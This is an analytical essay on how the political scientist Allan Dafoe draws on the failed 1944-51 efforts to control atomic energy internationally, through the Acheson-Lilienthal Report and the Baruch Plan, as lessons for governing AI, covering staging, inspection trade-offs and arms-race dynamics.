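# Allan Dafoe on the nuclear era as an analogy for AI governance

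## The postwar plans to control atomic energy, and why Dafoe studies them

Allan Dafoe is a political scientist who studies how governments, companies and international bodies might govern powerful artificial intelligence. Since at least 2018 he has looked for guidance to the early nuclear age, especially the years from 1944 to 1951, when scientists, officials and diplomats sought binding international regulation of atomic weapons and the materials and science behind them. They called this the international control of atomic energy. Their effort failed, and the United States and the Soviet Union each went on to build thousands of nuclear weapons.

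Dafoe studied war before he turned to AI. Before 2016 he was a professor at Yale, where he worked on peace between great powers and on reputation and honour as motives for fighting, according to the Oxford Martin School's short biography, *Allan Dafoe*. He then founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began as a research group at Oxford University and is now an independent non-profit. He left it for Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory, where he is Director of Frontier Safety and Governance, according to GovAI's *Allan Dafoe*. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report on how AI might develop beyond human level, lists him as an author from the laboratory.

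Dafoe draws on nuclear history in four texts. One is an interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), published in May 2018 by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice. Asked whether his work just continued older research on technologies such as nuclear weapons, Dafoe replied that AI poses very different challenges, but that many of his colleagues had read a good deal about the postwar attempts at international control. In *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda he first drafted in 2017 and published three months after the interview, he asked what the nuclear arms race could teach about a race to build AI, and where such analogies fail. He listed the collapse of the postwar plans as an episode to study, along with the arms control that led to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

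*International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), a working paper Dafoe wrote with the historian Waqar Zaidi, is the main text and goes through the episode lesson by lesson. In 2025 Dafoe gave 80,000 Hours a second, much longer interview, in which he discussed nuclear brinkmanship and the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 but not the postwar plans.

### From Bohr's memorandum to the United Nations

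The first proposals to control atomic energy came before the atomic bomb existed. The United States, with Britain as a junior partner, was developing the bomb through the Manhattan Project, and the two countries kept the work secret from the Soviet Union, then their ally. Niels Bohr, a senior Danish physicist, thought the secrecy was dangerous. He met the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, in May 1944 and President Franklin Roosevelt that August, and urged both to tell the Soviets about the project and start negotiating.

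Bohr set out his reasons in a memorandum for Roosevelt dated July 1944. He predicted an arms race and saw international control as the only way to avoid it. He wanted a full exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and some guarantee of common security. He offered nothing specific on who would check compliance, what would happen to existing weapons and plants, or who would hold the uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the field, groups Bohr's appeals with the later plans for an international body with a monopoly on dangerous work. Zaidi and Dafoe's account of the memorandum suggests that this gives Bohr too much credit, because others had to work out how international control would operate.

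In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's leading science administrators, told the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, that other countries could catch up with the United States within four years and that the United States could not monopolize the world's raw materials. They therefore advised sharing the science, keeping only manufacturing and military details secret, and sending in international inspectors.

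The question of how to control atomic energy became public in August 1945, when the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. By the end of the year scientists had formed groups to campaign for international control. In November Bush produced a fuller plan, which would proceed in stages and end with the United States converting its bombs to peaceful uses. The Secretary of State, James Byrnes, had hoped that the bomb would give him leverage over the Soviets. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he came to support a version of Bush's plan after he found that it did not. In December Byrnes took a State Department version to Moscow, where Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The General Assembly set up the commission in January 1946.

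### The Atomic Development Authority

The US government now needed a policy to bring to the new Commission. Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and the committee asked five consultants to write one. David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power agency, chaired the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the leading physicist of the Manhattan Project, had the most influence on the substance, and the other three were company executives. They produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), dated 16 March 1946, which soon became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

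In the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants first rejected a simple agreement to outlaw atomic weapons as unrealistic, and they did not think international inspectors would make it work. Inspection would be difficult, they argued, because a country needs much the same mines, refineries and reactors for electricity as for bombs. If governments kept those plants, an inspector would have to judge what each government meant to do with them, and a government could change its mind after the inspector left. The consultants also feared that competition for rich deposits of uranium and thorium, which lie in relatively few places, could by itself produce "intolerable tensions" between states.

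The postwar plans would have taken dangerous nuclear activities out of national control. Dafoe explained in the 2018 interview that this was because some parts of the nuclear cycle are inherently dangerous, and a country has no reason to engage in them unless it is considering a weapon. If no government may lawfully run a plant for these activities, inspectors don't have to guess at a country's intentions, because any unauthorised plant is a violation.

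The Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, would run these activities. According to the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, it would start with raw materials, owning the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium or controlling them through leases, and continually surveying for new ones. It would do all the mining and refining, produce all the material that could go into a bomb, and take over the American plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge. It would also have large research centres working on both military and peaceful uses. The consultants' plan relied heavily on internationally minded scientists to staff these centres.

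Everything else would stay with governments and private firms. The Authority would supply them with "denatured" fuel, which experts then wrongly believed to be useless for weapons. It would also license and inspect the civilian power reactors that ran on this fuel. In its letter introducing *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Acheson's committee welcomed a plan that left national and private research as free as possible.

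A government might one day seize the Authority's plants on its own soil. To guard against this, the consultants wanted to spread reactors and other facilities among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if the Authority or the United Nations broke down, no state would be less secure for having joined. This would have left states more evenly matched after a breakdown, though it would not have prevented one. That may be as much as any design could offer to states that did not trust each other.

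The United States had the most to give up. It would hand over its bombs, material and facilities in phases, and would continue its own atomic work until the Authority existed. The consultants conceded in the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that any plan of control would probably hasten the end of the American monopoly, but they thought the monopoly would end anyway.

### What Baruch changed, and what Gromyko wanted

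The administration chose Bernard Baruch, a financier and businessman in his seventies, to present the policy at the United Nations. Baruch did not want simply to present other people's ideas. In June 1946 he put the Baruch Plan to the Commission as official American policy. The plan kept the outline of the consultants' scheme but changed it in ways that Zaidi and Dafoe call more hawkish and more favourable to business.

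In his best-known change, Baruch proposed that the permanent members of the Security Council lose their power to veto its decisions on atomic matters, so that none could shield itself from penalties. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack. Under his plan, the Authority would own or manage only activities that threatened world security, and private industry would do much of the mining and refining that the consultants had reserved for the Authority. He also insisted that the first step be a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything comparable.

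Historians disagree about Baruch's motives. He may have wanted to put his own name on the policy, to limit American losses if the Soviets cheated, or to protect the independence of the nuclear industry. Zaidi and Dafoe think he probably had several such motives, and they note the harsher view that he designed the plan as propaganda.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June with a plan that began with disarmament, whereas Baruch's began with control of materials and ended with disarmament. Under Gromyko's plan, states would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty's entry into force. Only the United States had any, so it alone would have disarmed. Mines and plants would stay in national hands. A violation would count as a crime against humanity, but each country would set the penalties in its own law. Two United Nations committees, one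 to organise the exchange of information and one to monitor compliance, would answer to the Security Council, where the veto would remain.

No American government would have accepted early disarmament on those terms, and historians believe that Moscow did not expect it to. Yet Baruch fought hardest over the veto. Zaidi and Dafoe consider this a poor issue to fight over, because the veto probably had no strategic value. If a great power broke the agreement, the only real sanction was the threat of war, which did not depend on voting rules.

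The talks continued through the autumn as relations between the two governments worsened. In December 1946 the American proposals went to a vote, with ten countries in favour, none against, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council in one passage while counting the votes as the Commission's. It was the Atomic Energy Commission's vote, because twelve countries took part, and the Security Council then had only eleven members while the Commission had those eleven and Canada. The Commission could only make recommendations, but its report went on to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Observers took the abstentions as a sign that the Soviet Union would block the plan.

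The Commission kept meeting but did not resolve the disagreement. A United Nations index to the Commission's three reports has separate entries for an American authority, a control agency that the majority favoured and a Soviet control commission. Both countries continued their weapons programmes throughout. The American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American intelligence and military planners. Bush and Conant's estimate of four years, counted from Hiroshima, was about right.

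### Why this episode

As a graduate student, Dafoe studied whether societies can refuse a technology, which helps explain his interest in the postwar plans. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that a new technology only opens a door, and that military and economic competition forces people through it. His main example was Japan, which gave up firearms for roughly two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853 and ended its freedom to choose. International control was an attempt by competing states to refuse atomic weapons by agreement.

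Zaidi and Dafoe think the postwar attempt to control atomic energy stands out because great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race in a new technology, and influential people in the only country that had it considered giving up its monopoly. They could have studied aviation, chemical and biological weapons, telecommunications or the internet instead, since governments created or considered international rules for all of these. They rate aviation as the next best comparison.

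They list five properties that make the case relevant to AI. People recognised nuclear technology as powerful as soon as they learned of it, and made policy on that basis. The bomb appeared so suddenly, and its physics was so obscure, that nobody could be sure how it would affect war and diplomacy. A wide debate followed on ethics as well as strategy. Many people, including many directly involved in policy, saw a threat to human existence, which is why they were willing to discuss international control. National competition and a technological arms race began early. The technology also relied on complex science that was developing quickly.

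Most of this concerns how people understood and argued about the technology, rather than reactors or uranium. That suits the question that opens Zaidi and Dafoe's paper, which is whether powerful individuals would choose well between human flourishing and catastrophe.

In the 2018 interview, Dafoe called the period a unique moment "when we almost had strong global governance of a powerful technology". He told Wiblin and Harris that he largely blamed Stalin and the Soviet Union for the failure, and that the episode was not a clean test of whether binding control can work. The word "almost" is hard to reconcile with the paper he and Zaidi published three years later. They judge that the talks had more than enough reasons to fail, and that the American administration had already given up hope by the middle of 1946, about when Baruch presented his plan.

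## What Zaidi and Dafoe learn from the failure of international control

Zaidi and Dafoe put little weight on the American and Soviet governments' failure to agree, taken alone. They treat it as a single observation (n=1), because one large shock to decision-makers could have changed the outcome. They look instead at the many choices along the way: how officials took in new information, what they came to believe, and which strategies they settled on.

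One case can show that something is possible, such as a government offering to give up a weapon that only it possesses, but not how often it happens. Zaidi and Dafoe usually keep to this limit, but not always. They predict, for instance, that secrecy and security "will play a central role" in debates on governing powerful technologies, and one episode is not enough evidence for that.

They also had little evidence about the Soviet side, so they concentrate on the United States and rely most on one history, Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*. The lack of Soviet evidence matters less for lessons about what American generals told President Truman than for judging whether an agreement was possible. Stalin would have had to sign any agreement, so that judgement depends heavily on what he wanted.

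### Radical proposals with shallow support

The plans of 1946 went well beyond anything else governments were discussing. They would have bound states more tightly than the United Nations Charter did and reached further into their territory, and nobody made comparable proposals for other weapons in the 1940s. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that a scheme that would normally look naive can become official government policy. This is more likely if the technology is spectacularly disruptive and people feel that ordinary politics has broken down. Both conditions held in 1945, when people had just lived through a world war and many expected atomic bombs to destroy cities in the next one.

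The support was shallow. Stimson, the Secretary of War, changed his position three times in nine months. In December 1944 he advised Roosevelt to tell the Soviets nothing without a "real quid pro quo", such as more liberal rule inside the Soviet Union. By June 1945 he would also have accepted international control or a settlement in Eastern Europe in exchange. In July he wanted to make liberalisation a precondition for any cooperation on the bomb. By September he had dropped these conditions, and proposed that the Soviets refrain from atomic development while the United States and Britain shared peaceful uses and promised not to use the bomb.

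Stimson put this last proposal to the Cabinet just before he retired. Zaidi and Dafoe suspect that retirement made it easier, since he could leave a legacy at little personal risk, and they suggest that advocates look for officials who are about to leave office. The evidence for this is thin. Their other example is Byrnes. They date his demotion to December 1945 and call his committee on international control one of his final acts, but their own appendix lists him as Secretary of State until January 1947.

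Truman was interested enough in early 1946 to let officials write a proposal. He lost interest by the middle of the year, once he decided that concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy. Baruch's commitment to international control was weak at best. He and his advisers thought their plan was the most the United States could safely offer, and they preferred no agreement to a more generous one because they expected the country to stay dominant in atomic weapons for decades.

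Zaidi and Dafoe class Baruch, and perhaps Truman, as "realists", people who think about international affairs in terms of power and national interest. Realists were a minority among the supporters of international control, but they held high office. Some of them backed it because the public liked it and because they could blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed. Supporters of this kind can turn a proposal into policy, but they have little reason to make the compromises that would get it accepted. Even committed supporters gave up, and by mid-1947 Oppenheimer was asking the new American delegate, Frederick Osborn, to withdraw from the negotiations.

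Zaidi and Dafoe recommend broad coalitions. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report did well partly because Acheson brought the support of much of the State Department, Lilienthal spoke for liberal New Dealers, and Oppenheimer had the support of the scientists' movement. Byrnes, by contrast, shut sceptical congressmen out of his diplomacy in late 1945, and they undermined it.

Public opinion could push policy in either direction. In surveys from September 1945, about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the atomic bomb, although 90% thought the country could not keep it for long. A month later, only 17% supported control through the Security Council, while 67% wanted the major countries to agree never to use atomic bombs. In February 1946, a newspaper columnist revealed a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and support for international control fell among both the public and officials.

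### How secrecy distorted American estimates

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, controlled most of the government's information about atomic weapons. From November 1945 he usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, while Bush and Conant estimated four.

Groves was confident because he was secretly trying to buy up the world's uranium. In September 1944 he predicted that the United States, acting through the Combined Development Trust, could control 90% of the high-grade ore by the end of the war. He thought the Soviets would be left with poor ore that they lacked the technology to use. Because the buying programme was secret, people who heard the estimate could not examine the assumption behind it, which was wrong. Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard disagreed with him, but the project's rules on who could discuss what kept them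 from making their case.

His estimate convinced Truman. This mattered for international control because a government gives up much more by sharing a monopoly it expects to last twenty years than one it expects to last four. Officials could have corrected some of the error without secret information. Many thought a bomb project would be too expensive for the Soviet Union after the ruin of the war, but Zaidi and Dafoe note, crediting Carl Shulman, that Soviet national output in 1946 was roughly fourteen times the whole cost of the Manhattan Project.

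Military planners also did not know the size of the arsenal. In January 1946 the Joint War Plans Committee drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that called for 98 bombs, with another 98 in reserve. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the total of 196 to show the planners' ignorance. It does not quite prove this, because planners may ask for more bombs than exist, and Zaidi and Dafoe describe the 196 in one passage as a requirement and in another as what the planners believed they had. The reactions of senior people are better evidence. Curtis LeMay, then a senior air force officer, complained in 1946 that secrecy about the stockpile was hampering his service's plans. When Lilienthal told Truman in 1947 how few bombs there were, the president was visibly shocked.

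More openness would not have guaranteed better judgement. In October 1947 about 60% of Americans thought that the Soviet Union was already making atomic bombs in quantity. They were about as wrong as Groves, but in the opposite direction. Groves was also inconsistent about secrecy. In August 1945 he backed the publication of an official account of how the Manhattan Project had built the bomb, thinking it would be of little use to the Soviets. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. Zaidi and Dafoe also concede that secrecy sometimes helps diplomacy, because it lets leaders make friendly approaches that a hostile public would punish.

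### What the experts could and could not do

Scientists had the most influence where nobody else understood the subject. The others working on the Acheson-Lilienthal Report knew almost nothing about atomic energy, so Oppenheimer taught them and then led the drafting.

The scientists did much worse with presidents. Bohr left his 1944 meeting with Roosevelt believing that he had made an impression, but Roosevelt's main impression was that Bohr might be a security risk. Oppenheimer told Truman in October 1945 that he and his colleagues had blood on their hands. Truman later called him a "cry-baby scientist" and kept him away from policy after the report. The spy scandal and the choice of Baruch both caught the scientists unprepared. They had also spent much of their energy in 1946 fighting over whether civilians or soldiers should run atomic energy in the United States, which left them less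 time to examine the international plan.

The plan needed examining because it relied on separability, meaning how cleanly people can distinguish a technology's dangerous uses from its useful ones and keep them apart. Oppenheimer hoped to achieve this by denaturing the fuel, which meant mixing in another isotope. The consultants admitted that a country could remove the isotope with a large effort. Other scientists and Groves attacked the idea soon after the report came out, and Zaidi and Dafoe think the flaw was plausibly foreseeable. They recommend giving technical experts a central role in drafting proposals. The denaturing episode suggests that a second group of experts should then look for flaws in the first group's draft.

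Policymaking was disorganized. In November 1945 Bush complained that he had never taken part in anything "so completely unorganized or so irregular". Truman later gave Baruch authority over the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and this undercut the administration's own atomic experts. Baruch filled his team with friends who knew little about the subject, and Truman soon regretted choosing him.

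### Why staging favoured the United States

Zaidi and Dafoe do not think better policymaking would have saved international control. They call its failure overdetermined, meaning that the talks would probably have failed even without any one of the causes. As the American army shrank, officials wanted the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe. They also thought it gave them diplomatic leverage, and they did not much fear an arms race they expected to win. Stalin wanted his own bomb, and the two governments were quarrelling over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran. Even if both governments had wanted an agreement, they would have had trouble with staging, the order in which each side reveals information and gives up capabilities.

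Suppose that both sides had accepted Baruch's plan, and that inspectors had just finished the survey of Soviet resources with which it began.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Has revealed | Nothing comparable | Its uranium and thorium deposits, and probably much about its progress |
| Still holds | Its bombs, working plants, long-range bombers and overseas bases | An unfinished bomb programme, no longer well hidden |
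| If it leaves now | Keeps all of this, and the survey results | Cannot take back what it has revealed |

The United States could have left at this point better off than when it started. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", and it mattered more than the Security Council veto that Baruch focused on. The Soviet Union could also have left, but the United States would have known where to find Soviet uranium and perhaps where to aim an attack.

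Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, made the same point to Truman in July 1946. He wrote that the Soviets had only two cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium and thorium, and that the United States was asking them to show both before it decided whether to go on playing. The letter leaked in September, and Truman asked for Wallace's resignation two days later. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, had already asked why the Americans should go on making bombs through most of the process.

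Gromyko's plan had the opposite bias because it began with disarmament. According to a history published by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office of scientific information, he wanted states to consider how to check compliance only after the ban was in force. After his first stage, the United States would have had no bombs and no reliable knowledge of the Soviet programme.

A fairer first stage might have exchanged the survey for a declaration of the American stockpile. But Zaidi and Dafoe list the small number of bombs among the secrets the United States risked revealing in negotiations. If Stalin had learned that there were about seven, the American threat would have looked much weaker. The two sides would also have had to agree on what each disclosure was worth, but they disagreed about how strong each side was.

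### The transparency-security trade-off

Better staging would still have left the problem of inspection. Here Zaidi and Dafoe rely on *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), in which the political scientists Coe and Vaynman build a mathematical model of two rivals. One could build new arms, and the other wants to prevent that.

1. Arming is expensive, and so is responding to it by arming in turn or going to war. An agreement that avoids these costs leaves something over that the two rivals can share.
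2. The state that could arm is tempted to take its share and arm in secret. Its rival will agree only if it is likely enough to detect this.
3. Sometimes spies or satellites are enough. If they are not, the state has to let inspectors in.
4. Inspectors learn other things as well, such as where bases are and how weak the army is. The more they see, the better the rival would do in a war or an arms race.
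5. Beyond some level of openness, the rival would do better by exploiting this information than by keeping the agreement.

An agreement needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that it is unsafe. If deterring cheating takes more inspection than is safe, both states arm even though both would have preferred a deal.

Coe and Vaynman express the minimum as an inequality. Cheating does not pay when

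δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the rival detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is the total gain from having a deal, G is what the new weapon is worth to the cheater compared with being caught and punished, k is the cost of the work, and δ, a number below 1, discounts payoffs that come a period later. The left side is the chance of exposure multiplied by the reward the cheater would lose. The right side is the cheater's expected gain. In an invented example that ignores δ, if λ is 0.1, S is 10, k is 1 and G is 60, the chance of detection must be at least 44%. If G is 100 instead, it must be at least 89%, so a more decisive weapon requires more intrusive inspection.

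The model implies that the two rivals could always make a deal if inspections revealed only cheating, however strong the temptation to cheat. Distrust alone therefore can't explain why they fail to make one. The model also shows why a state that isn't cheating might refuse inspectors. Coe and Vaynman think Iraq was such a state before the 2003 war. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that ran his personal security, while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him.

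Coe and Vaynman do not discuss the Baruch Plan, but the conditions of 1946 fit their argument well. The United States needed inspectors because it had no satellites and so little intelligence about the Soviet Union that its planners struggled to choose targets. Stalin opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil, and inspectors could have located targets for a preventive attack or weakened his hold on the country. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without the Soviets seeing it as a threat to their existence.

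International ownership of the mines and plants would not have avoided this, because someone would still have had to search Soviet territory for hidden ones. A neutral inspector might have helped, because it could have reported violations and kept everything else secret. The Atomic Development Authority was meant to be international, but the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any such body to be "in reality, probably… American".

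The trade-off is the best supported of Zaidi and Dafoe's lessons, because Coe and Vaynman also find it in the arms talks between the world wars. The great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the dockyards, but not armies or aircraft, which would have required inspectors. The right sensor can ease the trade-off, though nothing suitable existed for atomic plants in 1946. In the early 1980s American negotiators proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised that they could not accept the same inspections at home. A few years later they devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of other missiles made there, and the two sides then signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

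### How much of the failure was Stalin's

In 2018, Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that he largely blamed Stalin and the Soviet Union. The 2021 paper does not outright contradict this. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of international control, and someone can deserve blame for refusing a deal that would have failed anyway. But the two accounts have different implications. If Stalin was the main obstacle, binding control might have worked with a different Soviet leader, and we can learn little from the episode about whether such control is feasible. A more cooperative leader would still have faced the problems of staging and inspection, if those were obstacles too. The 2021 account is better because it explains why a Soviet government with no plan to cheat might still have refused.

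Historians give Dafoe's earlier view some support. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) attributes the Soviet refusal to Stalin's unwillingness to limit national sovereignty when he was close to having a bomb. This overstates how close he was, since the first Soviet experimental reactor achieved a chain reaction only in the week of the December 1946 vote. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko's history of the bomb and the origins of the Cold War throughout. Craig and Radchenko write that Stalin did not much fear atomic weapons or an arms race, and expected to catch up or to compensate with conventional forces. They also think Truman began his presidency more willing to cooperate with the Soviets than Roosevelt had been at the end of his life, so Roosevelt's survival might not have helped.

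The historian David Holloway reviewed documents from Stalin's papers in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020). In October 1946 Skobeltsyn warned that the Soviet position looked weak because the government seemed to oppose any verification. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed calling for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved. Holloway does not read this as a missed opportunity. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and the call for inspection made the Soviet alternative more presentable while he tried to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly. The control bodies would also have sat within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

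Most of these documents date from the last three months of 1946, when neither government expected agreement, so they are better evidence of Soviet tactics than of what Stalin might have accepted a year earlier. Holloway also quotes Gromyko, who recalled forty years later that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb. Stalin, he added, "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons." By Gromyko's account, each leader had reason to expect the other to refuse.

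### The distant counterfactuals

Zaidi and Dafoe say both that the failure of international control was overdetermined and that a single shock could have changed the outcome. These claims can both be true only if the shock was very large. The alternatives they consider, which they call "distant counterfactuals", are all large.

The Soviet Union might have settled for a junior role in the world. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that this could have happened if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945 and more accommodating successors had taken over. According to the New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman has since argued that uncertainty after a change of leader can make arms control possible, which gives this scenario some theoretical support. Or the United States and the Soviet Union might have had fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia.

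They might also have been equal in both atomic and conventional forces. That would have made a balanced order of stages much easier to design, though letting inspectors in would have been just as dangerous. Or policymakers might have looked much further ahead and feared an arms race far more than they did. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this would have raised the value of a deal, so both sides could have accepted weaker inspection. This last change is the only one of these that advocates of control were trying to bring about at the time.

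The remaining possibility is that the United States might have stopped the Soviet programme by force or threats. This would have been a kind of control, but one country would have imposed it on the other.

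## Arms races, arms control and nonproliferation

In the late 1940s many people in the United States and Britain wanted to stop the Soviet atomic programme by force. Zaidi and Dafoe draw the lesson that even preventive war can gain support. Generals such as Curtis LeMay and Carl Spaatz favoured it while the American monopoly lasted. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States give Moscow an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known as a pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace. One listener remembered him recommending an actual attack in a speech.

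Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union's atomic plants. The public was tired of war and wanted its soldiers home, and some officials thought an unprovoked attack contrary to American principles. Many expected alliances and economic aid to contain the Soviet Union. An attack would probably have started a general war, in which the Soviet army could have occupied Europe for a year or more. The United States also lacked the means. It had 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and its planners did not know where to aim them.

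Officials who overestimated how long the U.S. nuclear monopoly would last saw little reason to bargain it away or go to war to keep it. Zaidi and Dafoe think that credible intelligence about Soviet progress could have set off a war. Inspectors under a control agreement might have supplied that intelligence, so the trade-off between transparency and security was most dangerous here.

As evidence that a strike was conceivable, Zaidi and Dafoe say that Truman briefly considered one in 1953, after the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb. This can't be right, because Truman left office in January 1953 and the test took place that August. If a president considered a strike after the test, it was Eisenhower.

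### How a belief can start a race

Governments can also start an arms race because of what they believe about each other. In 2018 Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that these beliefs need not be true. For example, a government might see no military value in AI but think that its rival does. It then has to worry about what the rival will build and what risks the rival will take, so it starts to prepare. The rival notices and has a reason to prepare as well.

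Dafoe's example was Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. News organisations repeated it widely, and national security experts took it seriously. Putin had made the remark, apparently off the cuff, at a televised event where he was congratulating Russian students on their science projects. It was neither official policy nor based on a military study. By Dafoe's account, Putin also said that Russia would share its AI with the world because a race would be dangerous, but this attracted much less attention.

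Dafoe concluded that people should be careful with the phrase "arms race", since talking about one can make it more likely. He also called it hyperbole to use the phrase for companies competing for staff or customers.

The Putin story shows that an alarming remark spreads quickly, but not that it led any government to act. Stalin's decision to speed up the Soviet bomb programme in August 1945 is also a poor example, because he was reacting to a bomb the United States had already used. The origin of the American programme is a better example. In 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned Roosevelt in a letter that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The German programme did not get far, but fear of it helped start the Manhattan Project. Dafoe's 2018 research agenda mentions the letter only as the kind of event that could set off an AI race.

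He says more there about Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. American intelligence knew about Soviet progress, and the Eisenhower administration did not want a space race and tried to calm the public. Public alarm still changed American technology policy within months. So a government that understands the facts may still have to race if its voters are frightened enough.

### What AI could do to nuclear deterrence

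In 2018 Dafoe also argued that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, a claim that does not depend on any analogy between AI and nuclear weapons. Deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Submarines and mobile launchers provide it because an enemy can't find them. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that even the AI of that time might find most of them using satellite images, undersea sensors and analysis of social networks. Faster missiles would also leave leaders less time to decide whether to retaliate. A government that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike has a reason to fire early. Dafoe presented this as a possibility rather than a forecast.

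### Ways out of a race

In the research agenda, Dafoe defines a technology race by the large gains from being ahead. Competitors are tempted to give up other things, including safety, to improve their chances. He lists ways out of a race in order of formality, from norms (a rough shared understanding of what is unacceptable) through agreements and treaties to permanent institutions. Norms can arise without anyone signing anything, but they tend to be crude. Treaties need more cooperation and can specify what counts as compliance.

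He conjectures that cooperation is more likely when six conditions hold:

1. Both sides see a strong interest in an agreement.
2. They otherwise trust each other.
3. They agree on what compliance means.
4. Each can check it easily, publicly and quickly.
5. Neither would suffer much if the other cheated.
6. Neither has much to gain by cheating.

Dafoe thought AI compared badly with other fields on the last four. He was more hopeful about the first, because both sides might come to fear an unrestricted race, and about the second, because China and the West were getting on fairly well by the standards of past arms races. He made that judgement in August 2018.

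He also described four kinds of international agency, each more powerful than the last. The weakest would only set safety standards, and he thought such an agency was feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. The second would also check compliance and authorise states to punish violators, and the third could enforce the rules itself. The strongest, modelled on the Atomic Development Authority, would have a monopoly on the dangerous technology.

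Dafoe names the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear facilities, as a model for the second kind. This overstates the IAEA's power. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, the IAEA can inspect and report violations to the Security Council but cannot act on them. Dafoe's other model, the World Trade Organization, fits better because it can authorise members to retaliate.

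Dafoe counts the arms control efforts behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a success. In the 1972 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to strictly limit their defences against long-range missiles. A country with good defences might hope to strike first and shoot down the missiles fired in retaliation, so its rival would build more missiles to overcome those defences. By staying vulnerable, each side reassured the other that a retaliatory strike would work.

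Neither of Dafoe's texts explains why these talks succeeded. The agenda cites a study by the political scientist Emanuel Adler on how experts spread the idea of arms control between countries, and Zaidi and Dafoe list the treaty only as a subject for future work. Unlike in 1946, both sides had large arsenals, so neither had to disarm first, and both had satellites that could detect large radars and launch sites without inspectors.

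The success was also limited, because both countries went on adding warheads and the United States withdrew from the 1972 treaty in 2002. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) find no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The 1972 treaty fits this pattern, because both sides could give up defences and rely on their offensive missiles. It is less clear what a country would rely on if it gave up advanced AI.

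### The expected cost of brinkmanship

In 2025 Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that nuclear brinkmanship has arguably done humanity more harm, in expectation, than the world wars. Expected harm is the harm an event would do multiplied by its probability, so it can be large even for a gamble that everyone survives. Dafoe gave no figures. If, for illustration, the two world wars together killed 90 million people, his claim would hold in terms of deaths if the expected deaths from a nuclear war during the Cold War exceeded that number.

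| Assumed chance of nuclear war | Expected deaths if it would kill 500 million | Expected deaths if it would kill 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 million | 30 million |
| 5% | 25 million | 150 million |
| 20% | 100 million | 600 million |

With the smaller death toll, Dafoe's claim holds only if the chance of war was above 18%, or about 0.5% a year for forty years. With the larger one, 3% is enough, which is less than 0.1% a year. If the future generations lost in an extinction also count, a tiny probability is enough. Against the claim, some of the risk came from false alarms rather than brinkmanship, and nuclear weapons may have prevented a third world war. Because the war did not happen, nobody can measure its probability well enough to settle the matter, so "arguably" is the right qualifier for the claim.

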